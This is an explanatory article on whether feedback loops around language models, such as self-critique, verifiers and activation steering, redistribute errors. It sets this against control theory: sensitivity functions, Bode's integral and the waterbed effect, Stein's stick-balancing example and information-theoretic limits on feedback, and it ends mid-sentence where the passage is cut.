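# Can feedback loops around language models create new failures while suppressing old ones?

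## What a feedback loop around a language model is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some of what it writes is wrong. Developers often try to catch the mistakes with a feedback loop, in which a measurement of the model's output or internal state changes what the model does next. For example, a model may reread and revise its own answer, it may get its code back when a test fails, or a controller may monitor and adjust its internal state while it writes.

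Suppose a language model answers ten questions and gets seven right, and its user then tells it to check its work. On the second pass, the model corrects one wrong answer and spoils a right one. The score is still seven out of ten, but two answers have changed, and anyone who relied on the one that used to be right is worse off. Long before language models existed, control engineers asked how often feedback fixes one error while introducing another, and whether it has to. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

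### The vocabulary of control

A heating system with a thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. The *plant* is the thing being controlled, here a room and the boiler that heats it. The *sensor* is the thermometer. The *controller* compares the thermometer's reading with the target temperature and adjusts the boiler based on the difference. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the temperature off target, such as a frosty night or an open window. A boiler on a timer runs from six to nine whatever the temperature, which engineers call *open-loop* control. The thermostat's control is *closed-loop*, which LibreTexts' *Introduction* defines as control in which some of the information that drives the output comes from measuring that output. Closed-loop control keeps the room near its target temperature even when nobody planned for the disturbance.

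*Gain* is how strongly the controller reacts to a given error. Suppose holding the room at 20 degrees on a cold night takes 30 percent of the boiler's power, and the controller adds 10 percent of power for every degree of shortfall. At 20 degrees there is no shortfall, so the controller supplies no heat, and the room cools until the shortfall produces enough heat to stop the cooling. The room settles between two and three degrees too cold. With a gain of 50 percent per degree, it settles about half a degree too cold. But radiators respond late, so a high-gain controller overshoots, then cuts the heat too much, and the room swings between hot and cold. Engineers deal with both problems by using a *PID controller*, which reacts to the present error (the proportional term), adds up past errors to remove the leftover shortfall (the integral term), and reacts to how fast the error is changing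 to damp the swings (the derivative term).

Feedback can also cause faults that a timer cannot have. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, lists instability and sensor noise. A closed loop passes the sensor's errors on to the system it controls, so if a lamp warms the thermometer, the thermostat will make the room too cold.

### Self-critique, verifiers and steering

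*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language models, treating the model as the plant and the user's instructions as the control input. An ordinary prompt is then open-loop control, because nothing measures the output. Developers close the loop in several ways, which differ most in where they place the sensor.

In *self-critique*, the model reviews and revises its own answer with no outside information. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) describes the same model as both controller and plant, and the model is also the sensor. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built a loop of this type in *CyberCorrect* and labelled every part. To measure error, OpenAI's GPT-4 solves the problem five times, and the system records the share of solutions that differ from the majority answer. GPT-4 also rates its confidence in each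 step out of 100 and judges whether each step follows from the one before. A weighted sum of the three results gives a severity score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.3 triggers a repair instruction.

One of their examples concerns a shop that takes 20 percent off a price and then another 15 percent off the reduced price. GPT-4 first gives the total discount as 35 percent. Three of the five solutions agree, confidence in the faulty step is 35, and the step fails the logic check, so the score is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.64. GPT-4 then recomputes and gets the right figure, 32 percent. The loop catches this mistake because GPT-4 makes it inconsistently and with low confidence. If all five solutions had given 35 percent, with no confidence rating below 90 and a pass on the logic check, the score would have been at most 0.035 and the wrong answer would have gone through.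 The loop can miss such an error because its sensor is not independent of the plant. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, make the general statistical point that extra samples can reduce random variation without removing a systematic error that all the samples share.

A *verifier* is any checker that accepts or rejects an output, such as a set of unit tests, a proof checker or another language model. It may simply reject the output and have the model try again, or it may also return a report. The method in *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) reports errors while the model is still writing its answer. Software extracts each mathematical claim as it appears and checks it without another model call. When a check fails, the software stops the model, discards whatever followed the faulty line and appends a note giving the unequal values of the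 two sides. The model still has to find the right derivation itself, and the software rolls it back at most three times per question. This check is independent of the model, because whether two sides of an equation are equal does not depend on the model that wrote it. A verifier that is itself a language model can be less independent, because two models with similar training can share a misconception.

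Even with an accurate sensor, a loop can fail if the model responds badly to the feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a program can check exactly, such as a required word count. After every unsuccessful draft, the program reported every remaining violation. With up to eight revisions, the weakest model, Qwen3 1.7B, satisfied all the rules in 17.4 percent of cases, averaged over three families of task, and the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 99.8 percent. The sensor here is outside the model, but the model must still both work out the correction and carry it out. Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured each model's gain by comparing the change in length they requested with the change the model made. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for any request from ten words fewer to twenty words more,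 a gain of zero. Qwen3 32B sometimes cut too much when the report called for cuts, and added too little when it called for additions.

*Activation steering* changes a language model's *activations* while it runs. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and the activations are the long lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment at each layer. To steer a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, researchers record the activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour and on prompts that don't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, r. Changing the activations from x to x + αr strengthens or weakens the behaviour, and the number α sets the size of the change.

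With a fixed α this is open-loop control, although the literature often describes it as closed-loop. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) interpret the common steering methods as proportional controllers with r as the error signal, and show that they have the same leftover error as the thermostat. But r is a difference between averages over two training datasets and doesn't measure the model's current answer, so the push is the same whether or not that answer needs it.

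Other versions do close the loop. Nosrati and colleagues describe LiSeCo, which uses a *probe* (a simple formula trained to read some attribute of the text off the activations) to score the current state at every pass. It applies the smallest sufficient push only when the score falls outside a chosen range. The probe does not rely on the model's assessment of its own answer, but it measures a stand-in for the behaviour, and the method's guarantee covers the probe's score, not the text a reader sees. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a PID controller to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, and recomputes the push from the measured error as the robot moves. It keeps the controller's gains small because a noisy error signal could otherwise produce excessive corrections.

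### Where errors can go

*Redistribution* means that one set of errors falls, another rises, and the same loop causes both. Errors can move between questions, as in the ten-question example. To see this an experimenter has to keep a paired log: the same questions, marked by the same rule, before and after. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, kept one for 500 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, solved alone and then again with a worked solution by another model, Mistral, in front of it. Accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. The log shows 32 wrong answers put right and 114 right answers made wrong. (Mistral's solution was not a comment on Llama's, so this was an added step and not strictly feedback, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

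Total scores don't show how many wrong answers a loop fixed and how many right answers it spoiled. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-critique. Reitich works out that GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen. Comparing each answer before and after the loop gives both counts, but it doesn't show whether the feedback caused the changes, because a model that picks its words partly at random will change some answers on a second try even without feedback. The experimenter therefore also needs a repeat run without the loop, or deterministic output, which Reitich used for the arithmetic.

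Reducing one kind of failure can also increase another. For example, a model that invents fewer facts may become more biased. Detecting this requires scores for many behaviours, including those nobody meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) scored 67 behaviours while steering three open models toward one behaviour at a time. In 33 to 50 percent of the pairs tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other, while steering in random directions barely changed the scores. Much of this change was a trade between longer and shorter answers, which is not necessarily a failure. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result, in which steering against hallucination (invented facts) shifted models' political agreement by between 25 percent to the right and 28 percent to the left. The steering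 in both papers' main experiments does not respond to the measured output, so the results are only indirect evidence about feedback.

A feedback loop can replace failures it measures with failures nobody measures, and this shift is the hardest to detect. A thermostat in the hall can keep the hall at 20 degrees while the bedroom stays at 25. Similarly, a model that revises its code until the tests pass can produce code that still breaks on inputs no test covers. An experimenter therefore needs a second measure that the loop never uses, and has to apply it to the outputs the loop accepted as well as those it sent back. *CyberCorrect* (Wu et al.) reports an overshoot rate for corrections that make an answer worse, but this rate depends on the loop's own severity score and counts a task only when that score rises by more than 0.1. If a right answer turns wrong while the score stays low, the change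 affects the reported final accuracy but not the overshoot rate. Because something always remains unmeasured, no experiment can completely rule out a shift to unmeasured failures.

A single accuracy figure shows none of this. It counts right answers across all the questions, so newly wrong answers offset newly right ones, and it measures only one kind of failure. If the loop uses the same test as its target, the figure covers exactly the failures the loop has been acting on.

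### Cannot remove, can add, must add

Arguments about feedback often shift between claims of very different strength. A loop *cannot remove* certain errors if it has no means of detecting or correcting them. A sensor built from GPT-4's own answers cannot detect a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time with full confidence, just as a thermostat with a stuck thermometer cannot respond to a cold night. This does not imply that the loop adds errors, since a loop that never acts changes nothing. Showing that a loop *can add* errors takes only one sound case. GPT-4's drop from 191 to 183 correct answers is a candidate, because at least eight right answers must have turned wrong.

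The claim that a loop must add errors covers every loop of some type, so it needs a proof rather than examples. Control engineers have proved such a claim for certain machines. It is called the *waterbed effect*, and it means that feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies amplifies them at others. For language models, the claim that every loop must add errors is false, at least for errors on other questions. Huang and colleagues also ran a procedure in which GPT-4 revised only answers already known to be wrong, and the score rose from 191 to 195. Reitich notes that, because no right answers were revised, the procedure must have fixed exactly four answers and spoiled none. The procedure used *side information*, which is knowledge about the right answer that reaches the loop from outside. Self-critique has no side information, and whether some narrower version of the claim holds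 for loops without it is a harder question.

Theorems from control engineering and information theory can prove that an outcome is impossible or unavoidable, but only for systems that meet their assumptions, and a language model may not. Counting the answers fixed and the answers broken describes any paired log exactly, but doesn't explain why the model broke those answers. Controlled experiments can show that a loop added errors, and how many, for particular models and tasks. Records of deployed systems show whether the same thing happens in ordinary use, but they usually lack a matching run with the loop switched off.

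## Why feedback that suppresses some disturbances amplifies others

The waterbed effect concerns *frequency*, which is how fast a disturbance goes up and down. In a heated house, the seasons disturb the temperature at a very low frequency, day and night at a higher one, and people opening the front door at a higher one still. Almost any disturbance is a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. In a *linear* loop, twice the disturbance produces twice the response, and the responses to two disturbances add. Each wave therefore passes through the loop independently and comes out at the same frequency, though its size and timing may change. An engineer who knows what the loop does to a wave of each frequency can work out what it does to any such disturbance.

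### The sensitivity function

Suppose a disturbance d pushes the output off target, and y is the deviation that remains when the feedback is on. The sensor measures y, and the controller acts on the plant to correct it. At a given frequency, the correction is Ly, where the *loop gain* L is a number that combines the controller's gain with the plant's response. Subtracting the correction from the disturbance gives y = d − Ly, so y = d/(1 + L). The factor S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity function. If L is 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains.

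Delays can make feedback amplify a disturbance. Controllers and plants take time to respond, and at some frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late, when the disturbance has already reversed. The correction then pushes the same way as the disturbance, and L is negative. If L is −0.5, S is 2 and the loop doubles the disturbance. If L is −1, the formula for S divides by zero, because the loop can sustain an oscillation without any disturbance. For other lags, L is a complex number that represents both size and timing, and |S| is the factor by which feedback changes the disturbance's size. At frequencies where |S| is above 1, the output would be steadier with the feedback off.

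### A loop that corrects the last error

A small example shows both effects. A machine cuts one rod per round. After each cut the operator measures the error e and moves the setting by k times that error in the opposite direction. Let d be the error the rod would have had at the original setting, and u the sum of the operator's adjustments so far. Then

e(t) = d(t) + u(t) and u(t+1) = u(t) − k·e(t).

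Subtracting the first equation for one round from the same equation for the next gives e(t+1) − (1 − k)·e(t) = d(t+1) − d(t). Engineers write z for a shift of one round forward, which turns this into (z − 1 + k)e = (z − 1)d, so that

S(z) = (z − 1)/(z − 1 + k).

S at a frequency of ω radians per round is its value at z = e^(jω), where j is the square root of −1. A constant disturbance has ω = 0 and z = 1. The fastest possible disturbance changes sign every round, so it has ω = π and z = −1.

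The sensitivity is zero at z = 1. If a worn stop makes every rod 1 mm too long, an operator with k = 1 removes the error after one cut, and an operator with k = 0.5 halves it after each cut.

At z = −1 the sensitivity is 2/(2 − k), which is always more than 1. Suppose k = 1 and the disturbance is +1, −1, +1, −1 mm. The first rod is 1 mm too long, so the operator shortens the setting by 1 mm. The next rod would have been 1 mm short anyway, so it comes out 2 mm short. The operator then lengthens the setting by 2 mm, and the third rod is 2 mm too long. The errors stay at 2 mm, twice what they would have been if the operator had done nothing.

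The loop is unstable when k is 2 or more. At k = 2, even a constant disturbance of 1 mm produces errors that alternate between +1 and −1 mm forever, and at larger k the errors grow.

Random disturbances that are independent from one round to the next contain all frequencies equally. With k = 1 the error is e(t) = d(t) − d(t−1), so each rod's error is its own disturbance minus the previous rod's. The variances of independent quantities add, so the operator's corrections double the variance. For other values of k, adding up the after-effects of each disturbance shows that the corrections multiply the variance by 2/(2 − k), the same expression as for the alternating case.

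| k | Size of an alternating disturbance is multiplied by | Variance of a random disturbance is multiplied by | The loop amplifies waves that repeat in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8.7 rounds |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 rounds |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 rounds |

A higher gain suppresses a wider range of slow disturbances, and it amplifies the fast ones more.

In quality management, the statistician W. Edwards Deming popularized a demonstration of the case k = 1, which he credited to Lloyd Nelson. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) describes the demonstration, in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target and may move the funnel after each drop. Under one rule, the person shifts the funnel from its current position by the opposite of the last miss, which is the operator's rule with k = 1. The marbles then scatter more widely than if nobody had moved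 the funnel. Two other rules are unstable and do even worse: placing the funnel opposite the last miss, measured from the target, and placing it over the spot where the last marble landed. The Deming Institute calls such adjustments "tampering".

The demonstration depends on the marbles' errors being unrelated. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that this situation is uncommon in continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. In the worked loop, if successive disturbances have correlation ρ, the rule with k = 1 multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which reduces it whenever ρ is above one half. If each disturbance is the last one plus a random step, the uncorrected error grows without limit, but the corrected error never contains more than the latest step. Whether the same controller helps or harms therefore depends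 on how well the last disturbance predicts the next.

### Bode's integral

No cleverer controller of this type could have avoided amplification altogether. Hendrik Bode published the mathematics behind this in 1945, in a book on feedback amplifiers, and Isaac Horowitz turned it into a statement about control in the 1960s, according to Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*. For a loop that acts in rounds, the result is

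∫ ln|S(e^(jω))| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from 0 to 2π.

The logarithm of |S| is negative at frequencies where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Halving |S| at one frequency offsets doubling it at another, because ln ½ = −0.69 and ln 2 = +0.69. When the integral of ln |S| over frequency is zero, a loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others.

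The rod-cutting loop satisfies this for every k between 0 and 2. From the formula for S,

ln|S|² = ln(2 − 2cos ω) − ln(1 + a² − 2a·cos ω), where a = 1 − k.

*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019), the paper on discrete time, uses in its proof the standard identity that the integral of ln(1 + a² − 2a·cos ω) from 0 to 2π is zero for any a from −1 to 1. Both terms have this form, the first with a = 1, so both integrals are zero. With k = 1, |S| is 2·sin(ω/2), which is below 1 up to ω = π/3. The area under ln|S| is −1.015 from 0 to π/3 and +1.015 from π/3 to π.

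The general result holds because the controller cannot act on a disturbance in the round it arrives. Substituting w = 1/z, where w stands for a delay of one round, makes S a function on the disc |w| < 1. If the closed loop is stable, S has no poles in the disc (points where it becomes infinite), and if L is also stable, S has no zeros there. The average of ln|S| around the edge of the disc, which is its average over all frequencies, then equals its value at the centre, w = 0. At the centre every delayed term vanishes, leaving only the loop's immediate effect on a disturbance. The controller takes at least one round to react, so that effect is to multiply the disturbance by exactly 1. The average of ln|S| is therefore ln 1 = 0, so a loop that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others.

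Bode's integral conserves a sum of logarithms, not the total error. If the average of ln|S|² is zero, the average of |S|² is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when |S| is 1 at every frequency. Any loop that meets the conditions and has any effect therefore increases the variance of purely random disturbances. But when a disturbance lies mostly at low frequencies, useful controllers can reduce the total error by shrinking it a great deal, even if a small disturbance at high frequencies doubles.

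Most machines run in continuous time, where frequencies have no upper end. The result there is

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0 for stable L, and π·Σ Re(p) for unstable L, taken from 0 to infinity.

The sum covers the unstable poles p of L, including any that belong to the controller. Each unstable pole corresponds to a motion that grows like e^(pt), at rate Re(p), if nothing corrects it, as when a stick standing on end begins to fall. Any unstable pole makes the total positive, so the loop has to amplify more than it suppresses. In discrete time, an unstable pole lies outside the circle |z| = 1, and the total over the full circle is 2π·Σ ln|p|. Emami-Naeini and de Roover check this on a magnetic levitation system with one unstable pole of size 1.2214, where the total is 1.26.

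### The conditions

The theorem assumes a linear loop whose behaviour does not change over time, although Seron and colleagues also treat some nonlinear loops. The closed loop must be stable, and the controller must not cancel an unstable pole of the plant with a zero (a point where the controller's own response vanishes). The simple form covers one input and one output. For systems with several, Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove the same totals for the determinant of S, whose size is the product of the loop's amplification factors in different directions. Such a system can reduce disturbances in one combination of outputs while amplifying them in another at the same frequency.

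The remaining condition is that, in continuous time, L must fall off quickly at high frequencies. Emami-Naeini and de Roover's continuous-time paper, *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), gives the standard requirement that L has at least two more poles than zeros, which makes it fall at least as fast as 1/ω². Seron and colleagues show that a slower fall also suffices if the loop contains a pure time delay.

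Without that condition, a loop can suppress some disturbances without amplifying any others. Seron and colleagues give the example L = K/(s + 1), where s is the continuous-time counterpart of z. The sensitivity is (s + 1)/(s + 1 + K), whose magnitude is below 1 at every frequency for every positive K. The correction never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, so it never reinforces the disturbance. Chen's *2 principles of feedback design* shows that if s·L(s) approaches a constant c as s grows, the integral for a stable loop is −πc/2, or −πK/2 in this example. Chen adds that practical mechanical systems have small gains at high frequencies. A motor, for instance, turns torque into speed or position and responds weakly to fast commands.

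*The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) analyses a controller that uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat. Its integral is also negative, equal to −π/4 times the product of three positive design parameters. This controller can suppress more than it amplifies, though it may still amplify disturbances at some frequencies.

In discrete time, the corresponding requirement is a delay of at least one round. Emami-Naeini and de Roover state their theorem for any "proper" L, which includes loops that respond instantly, but their proof requires the delay. If L were 1 at every frequency, S would be one half everywhere, and no disturbance would be amplified. A controller that has to measure an error before correcting it cannot respond instantly.

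### Stein's dirt and the balanced stick

Real machines limit how thinly a designer can spread the amplification that comes with suppressing slow disturbances, even though continuous frequencies run to infinity. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein (2003)), the printed version of a 1989 lecture by Honeywell control engineer Gunter Stein, explains why. Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Spreading the dirt thinly over a very wide range requires the loop to behave very precisely at very high frequencies, but real machines bend, their computers sample at limited rates, and their motors have limited power. Each machine therefore has an *available bandwidth* Ω, the frequency up to which its behaviour stays close to the design, and nearly all the dirt has to fit below it.

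The amplification can be large. Suppose a stable loop must cut disturbances to a tenth over the lowest quarter of its available bandwidth, Ω, and has almost no effect above Ω. Then ln|S| is at most −2.3 over that quarter, so it must average at least +0.77 over the other three quarters, and some disturbance grows by a factor of at least 2.15. For the same reduction over half the bandwidth, that factor rises to ten. Loops that act in rounds have a highest frequency, so they cannot spread the amplification over an unlimited range.

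Stein's best-known illustration is balancing a stick on one hand. If all the mass is at the top, a stick of length ℓ has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so short sticks fall faster. The most even way to distribute the dirt is to hold |S| constant up to Ω, and the integral then becomes Ω·ln|S| = πp. The smallest achievable sensitivity is therefore

|S| = exp(πp/Ω).

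Stein puts the available bandwidth of a human at about 2 hertz, or 12.6 radians per second. For a stick one metre long, p is 3.1 per second and the minimum sensitivity is about 2.2. The minimum rises to 4.2 at 30 centimetres and almost 12 at 10 centimetres. A higher sensitivity also means that the loop is closer to instability. Since S = 1/(1 + L), a sensitivity of 12 means that L is within a twelfth of −1, the value at which the loop oscillates on its own, and a slight tremor or a moment's inattention can be enough to close that gap. More skill would not lower the minimum sensitivity, but a faster reaction would, because it increases Ω.

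The same calculation applies to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds its nose would swing away from level flight with p = 6 per second, about as fast as a one-foot stick falls. The flexing of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited Ω to about 40 radians per second, and the engineers wanted good performance up to 3 radians per second. If |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to 3 radians per second and then stays flat up to Ω, the integral gives ln|S| = (6π + 3)/40 on the flat part, so the sensitivity there is about 1.7 (Stein reads 1.75 off a graph).

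Military rules required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees, so the loop had to remain stable even if its corrections came an eighth of a cycle late. A realistic version of Stein's design reached only 35 degrees. Several teams had used advanced design software without noticing that the requirement could not be met, and none found an acceptable controller. The aircraft flew under a special exemption and completed 374 test flights. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

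The Saab JAS 39 Gripen is another deliberately unstable aircraft. A prototype crashed on landing in February 1989 because of an unstable oscillation in which its control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second aircraft crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons before a further redesign succeeded. Strictly, Bode's integral does not cover these crashes, because a loop that has reached a limit is no longer linear. Stein interprets the speed limit as lowering the available bandwidth for large movements. An aircraft can then handle small disturbances well and still lose control after a large one.

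The choice of what to measure can limit how well a controller suppresses disturbances. Seron and colleagues analyse a pole hinged on a cart when the controller measures only the cart's position. To move the cart to the right and keep the pole up, the controller first has to move it left, which adds a constraint that more bandwidth can't remove. When the pole weighs as much as the cart, every stabilising controller amplifies some disturbance by a factor of at least 5.8. For the related problem of estimating the pole's angle from the cart's position, they recommend measuring the angle directly instead of looking for better estimation methods.

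### Delay and oscillation without frequencies

John Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech, and colleagues looked for a version of the waterbed effect that does not depend on frequencies. *Effects of Delays, Poles, and Zeros on Time Domain Waterbed Tradeoffs* (2017) shows that a controller that removes every constant error naturally creates oscillations and doubles the response to certain periodic disturbances.

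A water tank shows why. Water poured in stays until the controller drains it, and the controller's action takes T minutes to reach the tank. A litre poured in therefore raises the level for T minutes whatever the controller does. The simplest policy is to drain exactly that litre when the delay is over. But under a steady inflow of one litre a minute, this policy keeps the level T litres too high, because each litre stays in the tank for T minutes.

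Now suppose the owner requires a steady inflow to leave no lasting error. The level under a steady inflow is the sum of the after-effects of each litre, so each litre's after-effects must add up to zero. Each litre unavoidably raises the level for the first T minutes, so the controller must then drain too much, creating an equal amount of negative error. An inflow that never exceeds one litre a minute in either direction can push the level at most T litres off target under the simple policy, but 2T litres under the stricter one. The 2T error occurs when the inflow reverses direction every T minutes. A longer delay increases both errors. If the plant is also unstable, the error grows before the correction takes effect.

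The operator cutting rods faces the same trade-off, and lowering the gain k does not avoid it. For any k up to 1, if the disturbance stays at +1 mm until the adjustments have cancelled it and then jumps to −1 mm, the next rod is 2 mm short because the old correction is still in place. A small k protects against rapid alternation but not against this kind of jump. Leaving part of a steady error uncorrected reduces the error after the jump only by that amount, so if 0.1 mm is left, the rod is still 1.9 mm short.

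### Errors in the sensor

So far the sensor has been perfect. Suppose instead that it adds an error n to its reading, so that the controller acts on y + n. The correction is then L(y + n), and y = d − L(y + n). Solving for y gives

y = S·d − T·n, where S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The two factors have the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so S + T = 1 at every frequency. T, the *complementary sensitivity*, is the share of the sensor's error that reaches the output. If the loop completely removes a disturbance at some frequency, S is 0 and T is 1, so all of the sensor's error at that frequency reaches the output with its sign reversed. This is why a lamp beside the thermometer makes the room too cold.

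Unlike Bode's integral, this trade-off applies at each individual frequency and needs no assumption about how fast L falls off. In the loop L = K/(s + 1), which never amplifies a disturbance, raising K still makes the output follow the sensor's errors more closely. Seron and colleagues point out that |S| and |T| cannot both be below one half at the same frequency. But both can be large, because S and T are complex numbers and can partly cancel when added. For an alternating wave and k = 1.5, the rod-cutting loop has S = 4 and T = −3, so it quadruples the disturbance and triples the sensor's error.

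Designers can often work within S + T = 1 because disturbances and sensor errors tend to have different frequencies. Drafts and worn tools act slowly, while electrical noise in a sensor is fast. A designer can therefore make L large at low frequencies, where the sensor is reliable, and small at high frequencies, where it is noisy. This fails when the two kinds of error share a frequency. If the operator's gauge always reads 1 mm too long, the rods settle 1 mm too short for every k between 0 and 2, and the gauge shows the target length each time. The operator can find the fault only by measuring a rod with a second gauge.

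## How far the control theorems apply to language models

Bode's integral describes a linear loop that behaves the same way at all times and faces a disturbance that never stops. A language model is far from linear, since adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the answer. Control theorists have used information theory to show that several limits on feedback still hold without linearity, and that some apply to any controller, including a neural network. But these limits concern fluctuating signals rather than lists of right and wrong answers.

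### Entropy in place of frequency

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If a rod's error is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range w millimetres wide, the error's entropy is log₂ w, so halving the range removes one bit.

Feedback that only reacts to past errors cannot remove any entropy from the whole sequence. With two rods, each possible pair of disturbances is a point on a graph, with the first rod's disturbance on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The operator measures the first rod and shifts the second by an amount that depends on the first error. This slides each vertical strip of the graph up or down without changing its width or height, so the total area stays the same however complicated the operator's rule is. *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems* (Martins, 2006) gives the general version as a conservation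 law. If the controller follows a fixed rule and acts with a delay, the sequence of errors has the same entropy as the sequence of disturbances.

Bode's integral is a special case of an entropy measure that also applies to nonlinear loops. *A Nonlinear Version of Bode's Sensitivity Integral* (Iglesias and Zang) showed that for a linear loop, the integral measures the difference in entropy per round between the error and the disturbance. It then extended the entropy approach to nonlinear loops and found that the difference is zero if the system is stable without feedback. *Nonlinear extension of Bode's integral based on an information-theoretic interpretation* (Zang and Iglesias, 2003) developed the idea further, but *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (Yüksel, 2018) calls its conditions somewhat restrictive.

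Feedback can reduce error even when it leaves entropy unchanged. Fang (2014) writes in *Three laws of feedback systems* that the fight against entropy "would at best be a draw". Suppose each disturbance is 0.9 times the last one plus fresh noise with a variance of 1. Without correction, the rods' errors have a variance of about 5.3. An operator who subtracts 0.9 times the last disturbance leaves only the fresh noise, so the variance falls by about four-fifths, to 1, while the entropy per rod stays the same.

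The waterbed effect partly extends to nonlinear controllers. Martins assumes that the plant is linear, the disturbance is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the errors settle into a steady statistical pattern. Martins shows that Bode's total then cannot fall below its usual value for any *causal* controller, meaning one that uses only what has already happened. A nonlinear controller that suppresses such a disturbance at some frequencies must therefore amplify it at others.

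When the disturbance is not Gaussian, a nonlinear controller can reduce the error at some frequencies without increasing it at others. Suppose each rod's disturbance is +1 or −1 mm. In each group of three rods, the first two disturbances are coin flips and the third is their product. Any two disturbances are uncorrelated, so a linear controller cannot predict them. A controller that multiplies the last two can cancel every third disturbance and leave the rest alone, which reduces the variance of the error by a third, equally at every frequency. Fang's general bound allows this because its lower limit on the integral is negative when the disturbance is not Gaussian.

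### A floor under the error

The most general result limits the size of the error directly. Let d_k be the disturbance in round k, u_k the correction and y_k = d_k + u_k the error that remains. The correction may be any function of earlier errors. Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, prove that

E[y_k²] ≥ 2^(2h) / (2πe), where h = h(d_k | d_0, …, d_(k−1)).

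The left side is the average squared error, which equals the error's variance if the errors average zero. On the right, e is about 2.718 and h is the entropy of the new disturbance given all the earlier ones.

In the proof, every past error is a past disturbance plus a past correction, so the new correction depends only on past disturbances and the starting state. For someone who knows those, the correction shifts the new disturbance by a known amount, which leaves its entropy at h. Without that knowledge, the uncertainty cannot be lower, so the entropy of the error is at least h. A Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so a minimum entropy implies a minimum variance.

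Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian noise with variance σ², independent from round to round. Its entropy is ½·log₂(2πeσ²) whatever happened before, and the bound becomes E[y_k²] ≥ σ². No causal controller can get the variance of the error below the variance of the noise. Fang and Zhu point out that this includes learned controllers. The bound holds for every function a neural network might approximate.

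The theorem limits what a controller can remove, but it does not force any loop to make things worse, because a controller that does nothing meets the bound exactly. The operator with k = 1 doubles the variance of pure noise because it keeps acting on the noise, and it could stop.

Fang and Zhu also show that the largest possible error is at least 2^h/2. For example, if each disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and +1 mm, no controller can guarantee rods accurate to better than 1 mm.

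When a plant is unstable, feedback has to add variation to the plant's input, because without control the deviations would grow without limit. In a companion paper, *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), Fang and Zhu analyse a linear plant whose input is the correction plus the disturbance. If deviations in the plant double every round without control, any controller that stabilises it leaves that input with a standard deviation at least twice the disturbance's.

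### What outside information buys

All these limits assume that the controller learns about a disturbance only through its effects. Suppose instead that a second gauge measures the steel before the machine cuts it and warns the operator of the coming error. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, let such a warning reach the controller through a channel that carries at most B bits per round. For Gaussian disturbances and a linear plant, they prove that

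average of log₂|S| over all frequencies ≥ Σ log₂|p| − B,

where |S| compares the size of the error with the size of the disturbance and the sum covers the plant's unstable poles.

The side information relaxes Bode's limit by at most B. With a stable plant and a warning that carries one bit per round, the average can fall to −1, so a loop can halve the disturbance at every frequency. Martins and colleagues construct a case that reaches the bound. They give sight and hearing as natural examples, which let an animal react to something before it arrives.

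The ordinary sensor's capacity also limits how much a loop can suppress disturbances. *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005), which preceded their fuller 2008 paper, considers only the frequencies at which the loop suppresses disturbances. The total suppression, averaged over all frequencies, cannot exceed the bits per round that the feedback channel carries minus the bits per round needed to keep the plant stable. If a plant's deviations double every round, stability takes one bit per round, and only the remaining capacity is available for suppression. Yüksel extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear plants, where the average growth rate of small differences replaces the unstable poles.

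A related bound does without frequencies and continuing signals. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, consider a single action on a system in an uncertain state X and show that

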